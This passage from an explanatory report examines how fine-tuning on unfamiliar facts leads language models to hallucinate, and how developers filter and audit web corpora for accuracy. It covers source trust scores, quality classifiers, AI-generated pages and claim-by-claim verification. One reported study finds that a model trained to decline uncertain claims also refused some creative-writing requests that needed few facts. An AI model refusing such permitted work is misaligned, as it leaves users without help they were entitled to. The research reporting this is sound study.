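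Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each place to its country. In a simplified version, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes how strongly the model links Milan to Greece:

change = learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The learning rate controls the size of each training adjustment. Training on Bergadena affects the answer for Milan only if the model's representations of the two overlap, in which case many small adjustments can add up until the model answers "Greece" instead of "Italy" for Milan. The mistake resembles the earlier cases of confused names, except that no reader would confuse "Bergadena" with "Milan".

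The experiment is evidence against the model learning to guess about everything, but a model could also learn to guess only about things with ordinary names, and then the random codes would still do little damage. A later experiment suggests that a habit of guessing does play a part. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on ordinary chatbot conversations and varied how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model already knew. Every version of the training set included the same number of responses in which the chatbot declined to answer.

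When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on known claims declined 214 times. The model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims declined 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims declined 4 times. Interference between facts doesn't easily explain this large difference in how often the models declined. When they did answer, evidence supported 51.8% of the first model's claims, compared with 39.5% and 39.1% for the other two. Training on the equal mix therefore worked little better than training only on unknown claims, perhaps because an answer containing even a few unknown claims still trains the model to make claims beyond its knowledge.

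What the model learns may also depend on wording. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reasoning questions to teach models new facts about invented people, then tested them on questions about people the models already knew. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions worded like the training questions but with a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

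Dang and colleagues argue that learning new facts weakens the model's attention to the name in the question. This claim conflicts with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues found, and Dang and colleagues' own test only partly supports it. When they trained a model while keeping the output of its attention layers close to the original, it made fewer errors on questions from Wikidata, but its attention to the names fell even further.

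The evidence so far suggests that interference and a habit of guessing both contribute. That evidence comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and from PaLM 2-S, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in current commercial chatbots.

### Keeping old answers correct

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, but the model then learns few of the new facts. Early stopping may also be impractical for a training set that mixes many tasks, since each task may have a different best stopping point.

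Developers who only want to teach a model how to answer can remove unknown facts from the fine-tuning set, and Gekhman and colleagues found that this didn't reduce accuracy. The model trained on "maybe known" facts did better overall than the one trained on only the best-known facts, because it got better at recalling facts it knew less firmly. Developers can also adjust only the attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it still answered 93.1% of the test questions correctly.

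Developers can also use unknown facts to teach the model to decline to answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". After 50 passes through the set, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave false answers to about 21% of all questions, compared with 61% for the model trained on the true answers. It also answered slightly fewer of all questions correctly, 34% instead of 39%.

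Becker and colleagues extended this idea to longer answers. They split each training answer into atomic claims (statements that can be checked on their own) and asked the base model several questions about each. Another model then rewrote the answer without the claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall, or declined to answer if too little remained. In the test on 500 biographies, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model declined to write 252 of the biographies. It also refused some requests that needed few facts, most of them for creative writing.

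If the model needs to learn the new facts, developers can mix in old ones. Zucchet and colleagues found that this helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The order of the training data may also matter. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the total. It did almost as well on questions about invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and better than one trained on the same mixture in random order. Training on known facts last also helped with kinds of facts not included in that stage, which suggests that the model still stored many of the old facts but had trouble recalling them.

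*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that a model may use a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. Changing the training text or discarding some of the weight updates reduced this by 50% to 95%, and the model could still learn the new information.

Kaplan and colleagues had the most success with self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then added the unknown facts. From then on, the loss included a penalty for giving the possible next tokens different probabilities from the copy's:

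total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference from the copy

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. A penalty on changes to the weights themselves didn't work nearly as well. Self-distillation also reduced the fall in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers.

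## Judging a web corpus by its sources

In the experiments with fictional biographies, the researchers controlled every sentence in the corpus. Developers of large models can't do this, because their text comes from billions of web pages that nobody has checked. They can estimate how much of it is true by judging the websites it came from.

### From web pages to a training corpus

Most large open corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive built from regular scans of the public web since 2008. Each scan, or crawl, typically takes about two weeks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion captured pages per crawl across the 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. About 58% of the captures had at least 500 characters of main text.

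FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the main steps in building it. The developers:

1. extracted the text from each page;
2. removed adult sites, pages that a program did not recognise as English, and pages with too much repetition or other signs of poor text;
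3. removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares short fingerprints of pages;
4. applied further simple rules from an older corpus called C4.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. The developers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus repeatedly, along with any false statements on it.

The training corpus for Apertus, an open Swiss model, has 15.2 trillion tokens. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of them. A person reading 250 words a minute would need tens of thousands of years to read that much. Researchers can search the index for a false statement to check whether it was in that text, which would help with cases like GPT-3's claim about the Three Laws of Robotics. But they have to know what to search for,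 and finding a sentence doesn't show whether it is true.

### What a list of websites can show

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, which comes from a single web crawl from April 2019. Filters had reduced its English text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, partly by deleting lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark and whole documents that contained any word on a list of banned words.

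The website with the most text in C4 was patents.google.com. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked high. Up to roughly a tenth of the patents were machine translations, and many older ones were scans that software had converted into text. Such software sometimes misses whole words, and if it misses the word "not" in a true sentence, the version in the corpus is false.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated the age of the text by looking up when the Internet Archive first recorded each page. They dated 92% of it to between 2011 and 2019, with a long tail of older pages. The estimate is rough, because the archive had recorded only about 65% of the pages, some of them months after they were published. But age matters for undated sentences, such as the one about the Empire State Building being the tallest in the world.

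An audit of this kind shows where the text came from. Estimating how much of it is true also requires knowing how reliable each site is, and human raters can cover only a small part of the web. For example, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) uses ratings of 300 domains, or website addresses, from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news sources. By comparison, Visokay and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl included pages from 505,974 domains.

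Most of those domains are obscure. Visokay and colleagues ranked them by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. In August 2026, the lowest-ranked 99% of domains held 70.5% of the pages. These domains included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The top 0.001% of domains held 2.7% of the pages, and some of them, such as Vimeo, let anyone publish. Rating every well-known site would therefore still leave most pages unrated.

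### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google proposed rating sites automatically by whether the facts on them are correct. They used 16 programs called extractors to turn text into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

The difficulty is that this is circular. We could tell which sites are accurate if we knew which facts were true, and we could tell which facts are probably true if we knew which sites were accurate. The extractors also make mistakes, and far more often than the sites do. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated all three things together. In the basic version, the method assumes at first that every site has an accuracy of 0.8, and then repeats four steps:

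1. It estimates which triples each page really contains, giving more weight to reliable extractors.
2. It estimates the true value of each fact by a weighted vote among the sites.
3. It sets each site's accuracy to the average probability that the site's facts are true.
4. It estimates again how reliable each extractor is.

In one of the paper's examples, four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. Five extractors together produce 12 extractions of each answer, so counting extractions gives a tie. But the better extractors found "Kenya" on only a few pages, so the method treats most of the other "Kenya" extractions as mistakes. With four pages for "American", two for "Kenyan", and an accuracy of 0.6 for each page, the probability that Obama is American is 99.5%.

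The weight of a site's vote is

ln(n·A/(1 − A))

A is the site's accuracy and n is the number of possible false values. The formula assumes that a site gives the true value with probability A and each false value with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing A by (1 − A)/n shows how many times more likely the site is to give a value if that value is true than if it is false. Taking the logarithm lets us add the sites' votes instead of multiplying these ratios.

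Suppose there are 10 possible false values. A site with an accuracy of 0.5 has a vote of ln 10, or 2.30, so two such sites that agree have a total of 4.61. If a single site with an accuracy of 0.95 disagrees with them, its vote is ln 190, or 5.25. Its value wins, but has only about a 64% probability of being true.

The result depends on the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364, so the two weaker sites win by 11.79 to 8.84. Two sites that make independent mistakes will rarely pick the same wrong date, so their agreement is strong evidence that the date is right.

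### How well it worked

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples from over 2 billion pages. They could rate a page or website only if the extractors had probably taken at least five triples from it correctly. This left 5.6 million websites, about a fifth of those in the data, and 119 million pages, around 6%. The share of pages was smaller because most pages yielded very few triples.

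They then picked 100 websites with scores above 0.9, checked ten facts from each by hand, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, as on a site about Hindi films where nearly every fact was that a film's language was Hindi. The rest failed because their facts were unrelated to the site's subject or because the extractors had made errors, and no site failed because its facts were false.

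The scores also differed from popularity, as measured by PageRank. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy score. These checks are encouraging, but Dong and colleagues didn't hand-check a similar sample of low-scoring sites, so we don't know how many accurate sites the method rated as unreliable.

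The method worked better in a test when Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a database of facts, instead of assuming 0.8 for every site. A measure of how well it ranked true triples above false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied many of the answers for this test, which may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

### Copies, misconceptions and averages

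The vote treats sites' mistakes as independent, but websites often copy each other. Suppose a third site with an accuracy of 0.5 copies the false value that the other two agree on. With 10 possible false values, the three sites' total rises to 6.91 and beats the accurate site's 5.25, although the copy adds no evidence. This can reinforce the error, because in the next round the method raises its estimate of the three sites' accuracy and lowers its estimate for the site that was right. Dong and colleagues describe detecting copies across billions of sources as an open problem. Removing near-duplicates from a corpus doesn't solve it, since a site can copy a claim in different words.

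Majorities can also be wrong without any copying. The formula assumes that mistakes spread evenly over the false values, but popular misconceptions lead many people to the same one. A site that says humans use 10% of their brain gets support from every other site with the same mistake. Dong and colleagues tried a version that accounts for how common each value is, but it performed worse in their full model because they hadn't found a way to combine it with another improvement.

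Another limitation is that the extractors cover only facts of a fixed form, such as birthplaces. A site could get all its birthplaces right and still give dangerous medical advice.

Even a perfectly measured accuracy score for a site is only an average over its statements. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements from a site with an accuracy of 0.95 and 1,000 from a site with an accuracy of 0.5. Removing the less accurate site would cut the share of false statements from 27.5% to 5%, but it would also discard 500 true statements. Finding the 50 false statements that remain would require checking individual claims.

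Filtering would also remove the 500 true statements. If some of them were birthdays that appeared nowhere else, a base model trained on the smaller corpus would have to guess those dates. Filtering by source can therefore remove falsehoods that a model might repeat, but it can also lead the model to produce new ones where facts are missing.

### What quality filters measure

Developers filter their corpora for "quality", but this doesn't mean accuracy. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "quality" has no clear definition for training text. A common filtering method is to train a small program, called a classifier, to recognise pages that resemble a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia and books.

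*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested whether the scores from a filter of this kind tracked factual reliability. The researchers rebuilt the filter for GPT-3's corpus, which distinguished random Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages in the OpenWebText collection. They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With this many articles, the test would probably have detected any large difference.

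The filter's scores depended strongly on subject matter. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. For essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did.

Newer filters often select pages for educational value instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, a language model rated the educational value of 450,000 pages from 0 to 5, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). The developers trained a classifier to predict these ratings and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU.

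This filter may favour accurate pages indirectly. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the filter selects more text from sites such as britannica.com and phys.org. The filter for another corpus, DCLM, instead favours question-and-answer sites, including reddit.com. But because the first filter scores pages for educational value, a clear lesson on a discredited theory could still score well, and a correct train timetable would probably score badly.

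Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, showed that writing style alone can change the score FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives a page. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas, and about 6% of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it. If the model followed its instructions, the rewritten pages were as true as the originals.

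The ratings that such classifiers learn from may also be too generous. On 100 pages, human raters gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than those from a language model following the same instructions. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Developers could make accuracy an explicit criterion for judging pages. For the French-English models in *Gaperon* (2025), the criteria for labeling pages included factual reliability and the use of credible sources. But the developers trained their classifier only on the overall quality label, so other strengths could offset a page's poor accuracy.

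### Whether reliable sources make models more truthful

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists, and less to unreliable text. They suggested adding texts labeled for truthfulness, and information such as maps and sensor readings that helps show whether statements are true. They also suggested having models look up facts in trusted sources instead of relying on memory. Truthfulness then depends largely on having reliable sources to consult.

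The clearest test of the proposal about weights would compare two base models that differ only in the sources of their training text, but most of the evidence is less direct. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared a fine-tuning set filtered by checking its claims against outside documents with one filtered by the model's own estimates of which claims were true. The second set contained fewer claims that the documents supported, but the model trained on it wrote more factual text. This result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts can do harm. It also means that a more accurate training set doesn't always produce a more accurate model, although this may not hold for a base model's much larger corpus.

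A model may also learn for itself which sources to trust. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on two news sources' conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots. Other examples in the training data agreed with one source more often than the other, and the models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. They could do this because the text named its sources, so a model can't detect a false claim on an anonymous page this way.

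Larger models seem to agree with trusted publishers more often. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 models on claims from fact-checking articles. The smallest models agreed with the fact-checkers little more often than chance, while the best result among larger models was 80%. More recently, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when sources conflict, models prefer facts from the more reputable ones. It also proposes fine-tuning to make models insensitive to how often a claim is repeated, a problem similar to counting copied votes.

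Stricter filtering leaves less text to learn from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) questions whether developers with enough computing power need to filter at all, since models have generally improved with more data. Models trained on unfiltered text could still repeat its falsehoods, even if they perform well on general tests.

### AI-generated pages

Evans and colleagues warned that AI systems would eventually generate most of the text on the web, which could make web text difficult to filter for accuracy. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If it kept growing at the later rate, it would pass half of pages in late 2029.

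The estimate comes from 5.1 million pages and two programs that detect AI-generated text. The researchers measured how often the programs wrongly flagged pages from before 2022 and how often they missed known AI text, then corrected for both kinds of error. The figure covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text. It includes human writing that someone improved with a chatbot, and it doesn't measure how many of the pages contain false statements.

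The share varied widely between kinds of site.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Domains ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Domains ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Domains ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Best-connected domains | 11.6% |
| Least-connected domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

AI-generated text makes both ways of judging pages less reliable. A chatbot can write a false claim in the style of an encyclopedia, which educational filters tend to favour. If a hundred website owners ask the same chatbot for someone's birthday, many may publish the same wrong date. A program that looks for copies would find nothing, because the owners didn't copy each other, and a weighted vote would count their agreement as strong evidence.

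## Checking a web corpus claim by claim

Instead of scoring whole websites, researchers can check individual statements. Nobody can do this for billions of pages, but a random sample is enough to estimate the share of false statements. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Draw passages at random from the corpus.
2. Cut each passage into atomic claims, or single checkable statements, and set aside text that claims nothing.
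3. Search for evidence for and against each claim.
4. Have a verifier, which may be a person or a program, label each claim true, false or not checkable.
5. Calculate the share of false claims, correct it for the verifier's mistakes and give a margin of error.

### Which sentences can be true or false

Consider this invented web page about an old mill:

> Bramwick Mill opened in 1780 and has three floors. It is the prettiest building in the county. The mayor says that the mill is haunted. In the novel *The Miller's Ghost*, a detective finds a body in the cellar. The mill employs 40 people. The café here is open until six today. Since the new owner arrived, two visitors have fallen ill. Book your table now!

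The eight sentences contain seven checkable claims.

| Sentence | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Opened in 1780, three floors | Two separate claims |
| Prettiest building | Nothing, because it is an opinion |
| The mayor says it is haunted | Whether the mayor says so |
| The detective in the novel | What happens in the novel |
| Employs 40 people | The number of staff on the date of the page |
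| Open until six today | The opening hours, given the place and the date |
| Two visitors have fallen ill | Whether they fell ill after the owner arrived |
| Book your table | Nothing, because it is a request |

The sentence about the mayor is true if the mayor says the mill is haunted, even though the mill isn't haunted. The novel is harder to check because its text would read "The detective found a body in the cellar", without the words "in the novel". A verifier given only this sentence might mark it false, although the novelist isn't claiming it happened.

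If a page says a mill has 40 employees, which was true in 2015, but the mill now has 12, the audit needs a rule about which date counts. Checkers also have to replace words such as "here" and "today" with a place and a date before they can check a claim, and many pages don't give them.

Cutting up the text can also introduce errors. A program that shortens the sentence about the mayor to "The mill is haunted" turns a true statement into a false one. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o split Wikipedia passages into atomic claims. A filter selected 1,880 claims that other passages seemed to contradict, and 955 remained after people checked whether each claim faithfully reflected its passage. The share of badly cut claims is probably lower in an unfiltered set, since such claims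 are more likely to contradict something.

Even some claims that journalists have chosen to check can't be assessed from their text alone. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (*Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, 2025) used language models to filter an existing collection of 43,483 fact-checked claims. Only 33,430 of them (77%) contained enough information to assess whether they were true.

### A correct number in a misleading sentence

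The sentence about the two visitors may be true and still falsely suggest that the new owner made them ill. A verifier that checks only what the sentence states will label it true.

A false claim can also pair a correct number with the wrong description, as happened in Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had reported taking legal action against 183 people and charging 24 people over allegedly deliberate fires. The posts turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on these posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Over three training runs, 15 of 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave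 the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages, varying the number and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts the model had learned this story from.

| Wording in the training passages | Number given | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 |
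| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |

A verifier that compared only the numbers would accept "24 arrests for arson". But the police had reported 24 people charged, which is not the same as arrested, so the passage was not entirely true. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a wholly true sentence can teach a model a falsehood. It shows that a model can learn a misleading story from the wording alone, although the evidence comes from one story, one model and a few dozen answers.

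A sentence that is literally true might still suggest something false. "Police took legal action against 183 people during the bushfires" agrees with the police report, but some readers will wrongly conclude that there were 183 arsonists. An audit could list such suggestions as separate claims and check them too, but a sentence can suggest many things, and two auditors may not agree on what they are.

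### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Checking claims against each other doesn't require an outside source. For example, Wikipedia's articles on the architect Oscar Niemeyer and his colleague Lúcio Costa contradicted each other about Costa's age. The Niemeyer article stated that Costa was 29 in 1936, but the Costa article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would have made him 34 for most of that year.

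Semnani and colleagues built a program called CLAIRE to look for such contradictions. It uses a language model that alternates between searching Wikipedia and assessing the results, and it scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to conflict with another passage. It also gathers background to tell apart people and things with similar names. They applied it to 700 atomic claims drawn at random from the 1 November 2024 version of the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed a contradiction for 23.

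That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval is between 37.6 million and 121.9 million claims. Semnani and colleagues describe 3.3% as a lower bound, because CLAIRE will have missed some contradictions. But the sample could by chance have contained a higher share of contradictions than the encyclopedia as a whole, so the cautious lower bound is 1.6%.

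A contradiction proves that at least one claim is wrong but doesn't show which. Costa's age, his date of birth, or both may be wrong. Finding the error requires consulting the original sources, because even articles that agree may have copied the same mistake.

The share of contradicted claims is not the share of false ones. Suppose ten Wikipedia articles give the right date for a battle and one gives the wrong date. Each of the 11 claims contradicts at least one other, but only one is false. A search for contradictions also can't find a false claim that no other article mentions.

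Many of the contradictions are small. Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradicted claims from prominent articles, and 54.7% involved numbers. In 23.0% of all 331, the numbers differed by one unit, often a year. A wider web corpus would probably contain more serious conflicts, because it includes sites that disagree about medicine, politics and history. It would also contain many more apparent conflicts from fiction, old pages and shared names.

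In a much smaller audit, described in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) checked 40 training answers against outside sources. The answers came from a set that Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, had written to train a chatbot to advise students. Estimates of the share containing a factual error ranged from 28% to 40%, even though every conversation in the set had passed automatic format checks. After fine-tuning, the chatbot made four errors on sensitive topics such as admissions and scholarships, and Hosen found all four in the training answers.

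These percentages are much higher than Wikipedia's partly because they count whole answers. If each answer contains ten claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of answers will contain an error. The percentages also come from only 40 answers and a single judge, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

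CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of its sample, almost twice the 3.3% that people confirmed. False alarms have a large effect when most claims are true, because there are so many true claims to flag by mistake.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a corpus are false, and that a verifier catches 80% of false claims but also wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In a sample of 10,000 claims:

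- 500 are false, and the verifier flags 400 of them;
- 9,500 are true, and the verifier flags 475 of them.

The verifier flags 875 claims as false, or 8.75% of the corpus, but more than half of the flagged claims are true.

If we know how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, we can work back to the real share. Let p be the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The reported share, r, is

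r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

With the figures above, p = (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0375/0.75 = 0.05, or 5%. Visokay and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they estimated how many web pages contain AI-generated text.

The correction depends on accurate values of s and f. If the verifier really flagged 6% of true claims but we assumed 5%, it would flag 9.7% of the sample, and the formula would turn this into 6.3%, which is 1.3 points too high. Measuring f to within one point takes about 1,800 claims that people have confirmed are true. It might then be easier to have people label the whole sample, unless the verifier will be used on many more samples.

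Sampling adds its own uncertainty. If 5% of claims are false and every label is correct, the 95% margin of error for a sample of n independent claims is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/n)

For a sample of 1,000 claims, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. The margin is practically the same whether the corpus has 15 million tokens or 15 trillion. Halving the margin requires four times as many claims. If the labels come from the imperfect verifier above, the margin after correction grows to about 2.3 points, even when s and f are known exactly.

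The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same page. A hoax may contain 20 false claims and a good reference page none. In the extreme case where every page is either entirely true or entirely false, 1,000 claims from 50 pages give no more information than 50 independent claims, and the margin is about 6 points. Taking a few claims from each of many pages is therefore better than taking many claims from a few.

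### How reliable verifiers are

The hypothetical verifier made far fewer mistakes than real programs have made on difficult claims. Saju and colleagues tested five language models on claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it left 43% of the claims unclassified. The smallest Llama 3.1 model left only 10% unclassified and was 63% accurate. All the models made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions, which is a problem for an audit that consists mostly of factual claims.

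A verifier with such accuracy might catch 73% of false claims and correctly pass 73% of true ones. In a corpus where 5% of claims are false, it would label about 29% of them false. This is only an illustration, because models may do better on ordinary claims than on the disputed ones that fact-checkers choose, and newer models may do better on both.

Fact-checking depends heavily on access to evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that weights each rating equally and has a maximum of 1. Extra reasoning raised scores by an average of 0.06. Web search helped OpenAI's models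 moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful sources.

When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. But those articles contain PolitiFact's assessment of the claims, so the models were largely reading the answer. No such article exists for an ordinary claim from a web page.

A verifier can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final label, using an open model with 9 billion parameters. They first gave it small collections of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. A single search then found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, the system labeled 34 claims "not enough information" when it should have called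 them true or false, and it had complete evidence for 33 of these. In 15 of those 33 cases the model declined to decide, and in the other 18 automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overruled its decision.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected that no passage supported the claim and changed the label to "not enough information".

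Finding evidence became a problem when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate searches didn't recover the loss. Better search alone would therefore fix only some of the errors. The study used a small model, but ten models from eight families also declined to decide or had verdicts overruled when they judged identical evidence.

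Some mistakes come from the claims themselves. The programs that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people with the same name. One claim was that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, while another article gave 1805, but these were the birth years of a son and his father. The programs also mistook rounded numbers for errors, compared facts from different years, and treated "Alice believes Earth is flat" as contradicting "Bob believes Earth is round". On a set of contested claims, CLAIRE agreed with the human labels only 69.3% of the time.

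### Unverifiable is not the same as false

Forcing every claim into "true" or "false" can greatly change an audit's result. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with the subjects each article linked to. GPT-5-mini alone produced about a million articles. The researchers split a sample of articles into atomic claims, and another model compared these with Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient to judge the remaining 30.5%.

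The error rate is 1.2% if all the unverifiable claims are true and 31.7% if they are all false. Leaving them out gives 1.7%, but this assumes that unverifiable claims are false as often as the others. That is doubtful, because a language model is more likely to invent details about obscure subjects, where evidence is hardest to find. Reporting all three shares is therefore less misleading than giving a single error rate.

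Whether a claim is labeled "unverifiable" depends on the available evidence as well as the claim. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims on a page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six unverifiable. When the researchers added evidence from other websites, it supported five of those six.

Coverage also explains most of the difference between well-known and obscure subjects. Among articles one link away from the starting point, 4.0% of claims were unverifiable and 2.0% were refuted. Six links away, 43.0% were unverifiable and 1.0% were refuted. The lower share of refuted claims doesn't show that the model was more accurate about obscure subjects, because a birthday it invented for someone whom no website mentions would be counted as unverifiable, not refuted.

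A language model wrote these articles, so the percentages don't describe a training corpus. But an audit of web text would face the same difficulty, because the web is full of local events, small businesses and private lives that only one page mentions.

### Why fact-checkers' archives can't give the rate

Fact-checkers have already labeled hundreds of thousands of claims, which might be an alternative to drawing a new sample. Many of their verdicts are in ClaimReview, a shared format that lets search engines and other programs find them. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 of these claims, which 236 organisations had checked between January 2019 and April 2024. Fact-checkers had rated more than 75% of the claims in the database false or misleading.

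Fact-checkers have limited time, so they check claims that seem both doubtful and harmful, not well-known facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Their results therefore don't show that three quarters of what people write is false.

The archive is compatible with very different rates of falsehood among all claims. If 5% of all claims were false, fact-checkers would have to be 57 times as likely to choose a false claim as a true one for 75% of the archive to be false. If 20% were false, they would have to be only 12 times as likely. To calculate either the rate of falsehood or how strongly fact-checkers favour false claims from the archive, we would need to know the other.

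Archives are still useful for testing verifiers, and Saju and colleagues used them this way, as did the Stanford researchers. They are less suitable for measuring how often a verifier flags true claims in a corpus. The true claims in an archive are ones that somebody found suspicious, so a verifier may flag them more often than ordinary statements. To correct an audit, we need error rates for claims drawn from the corpus itself.

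### Rare falsehoods that do harm

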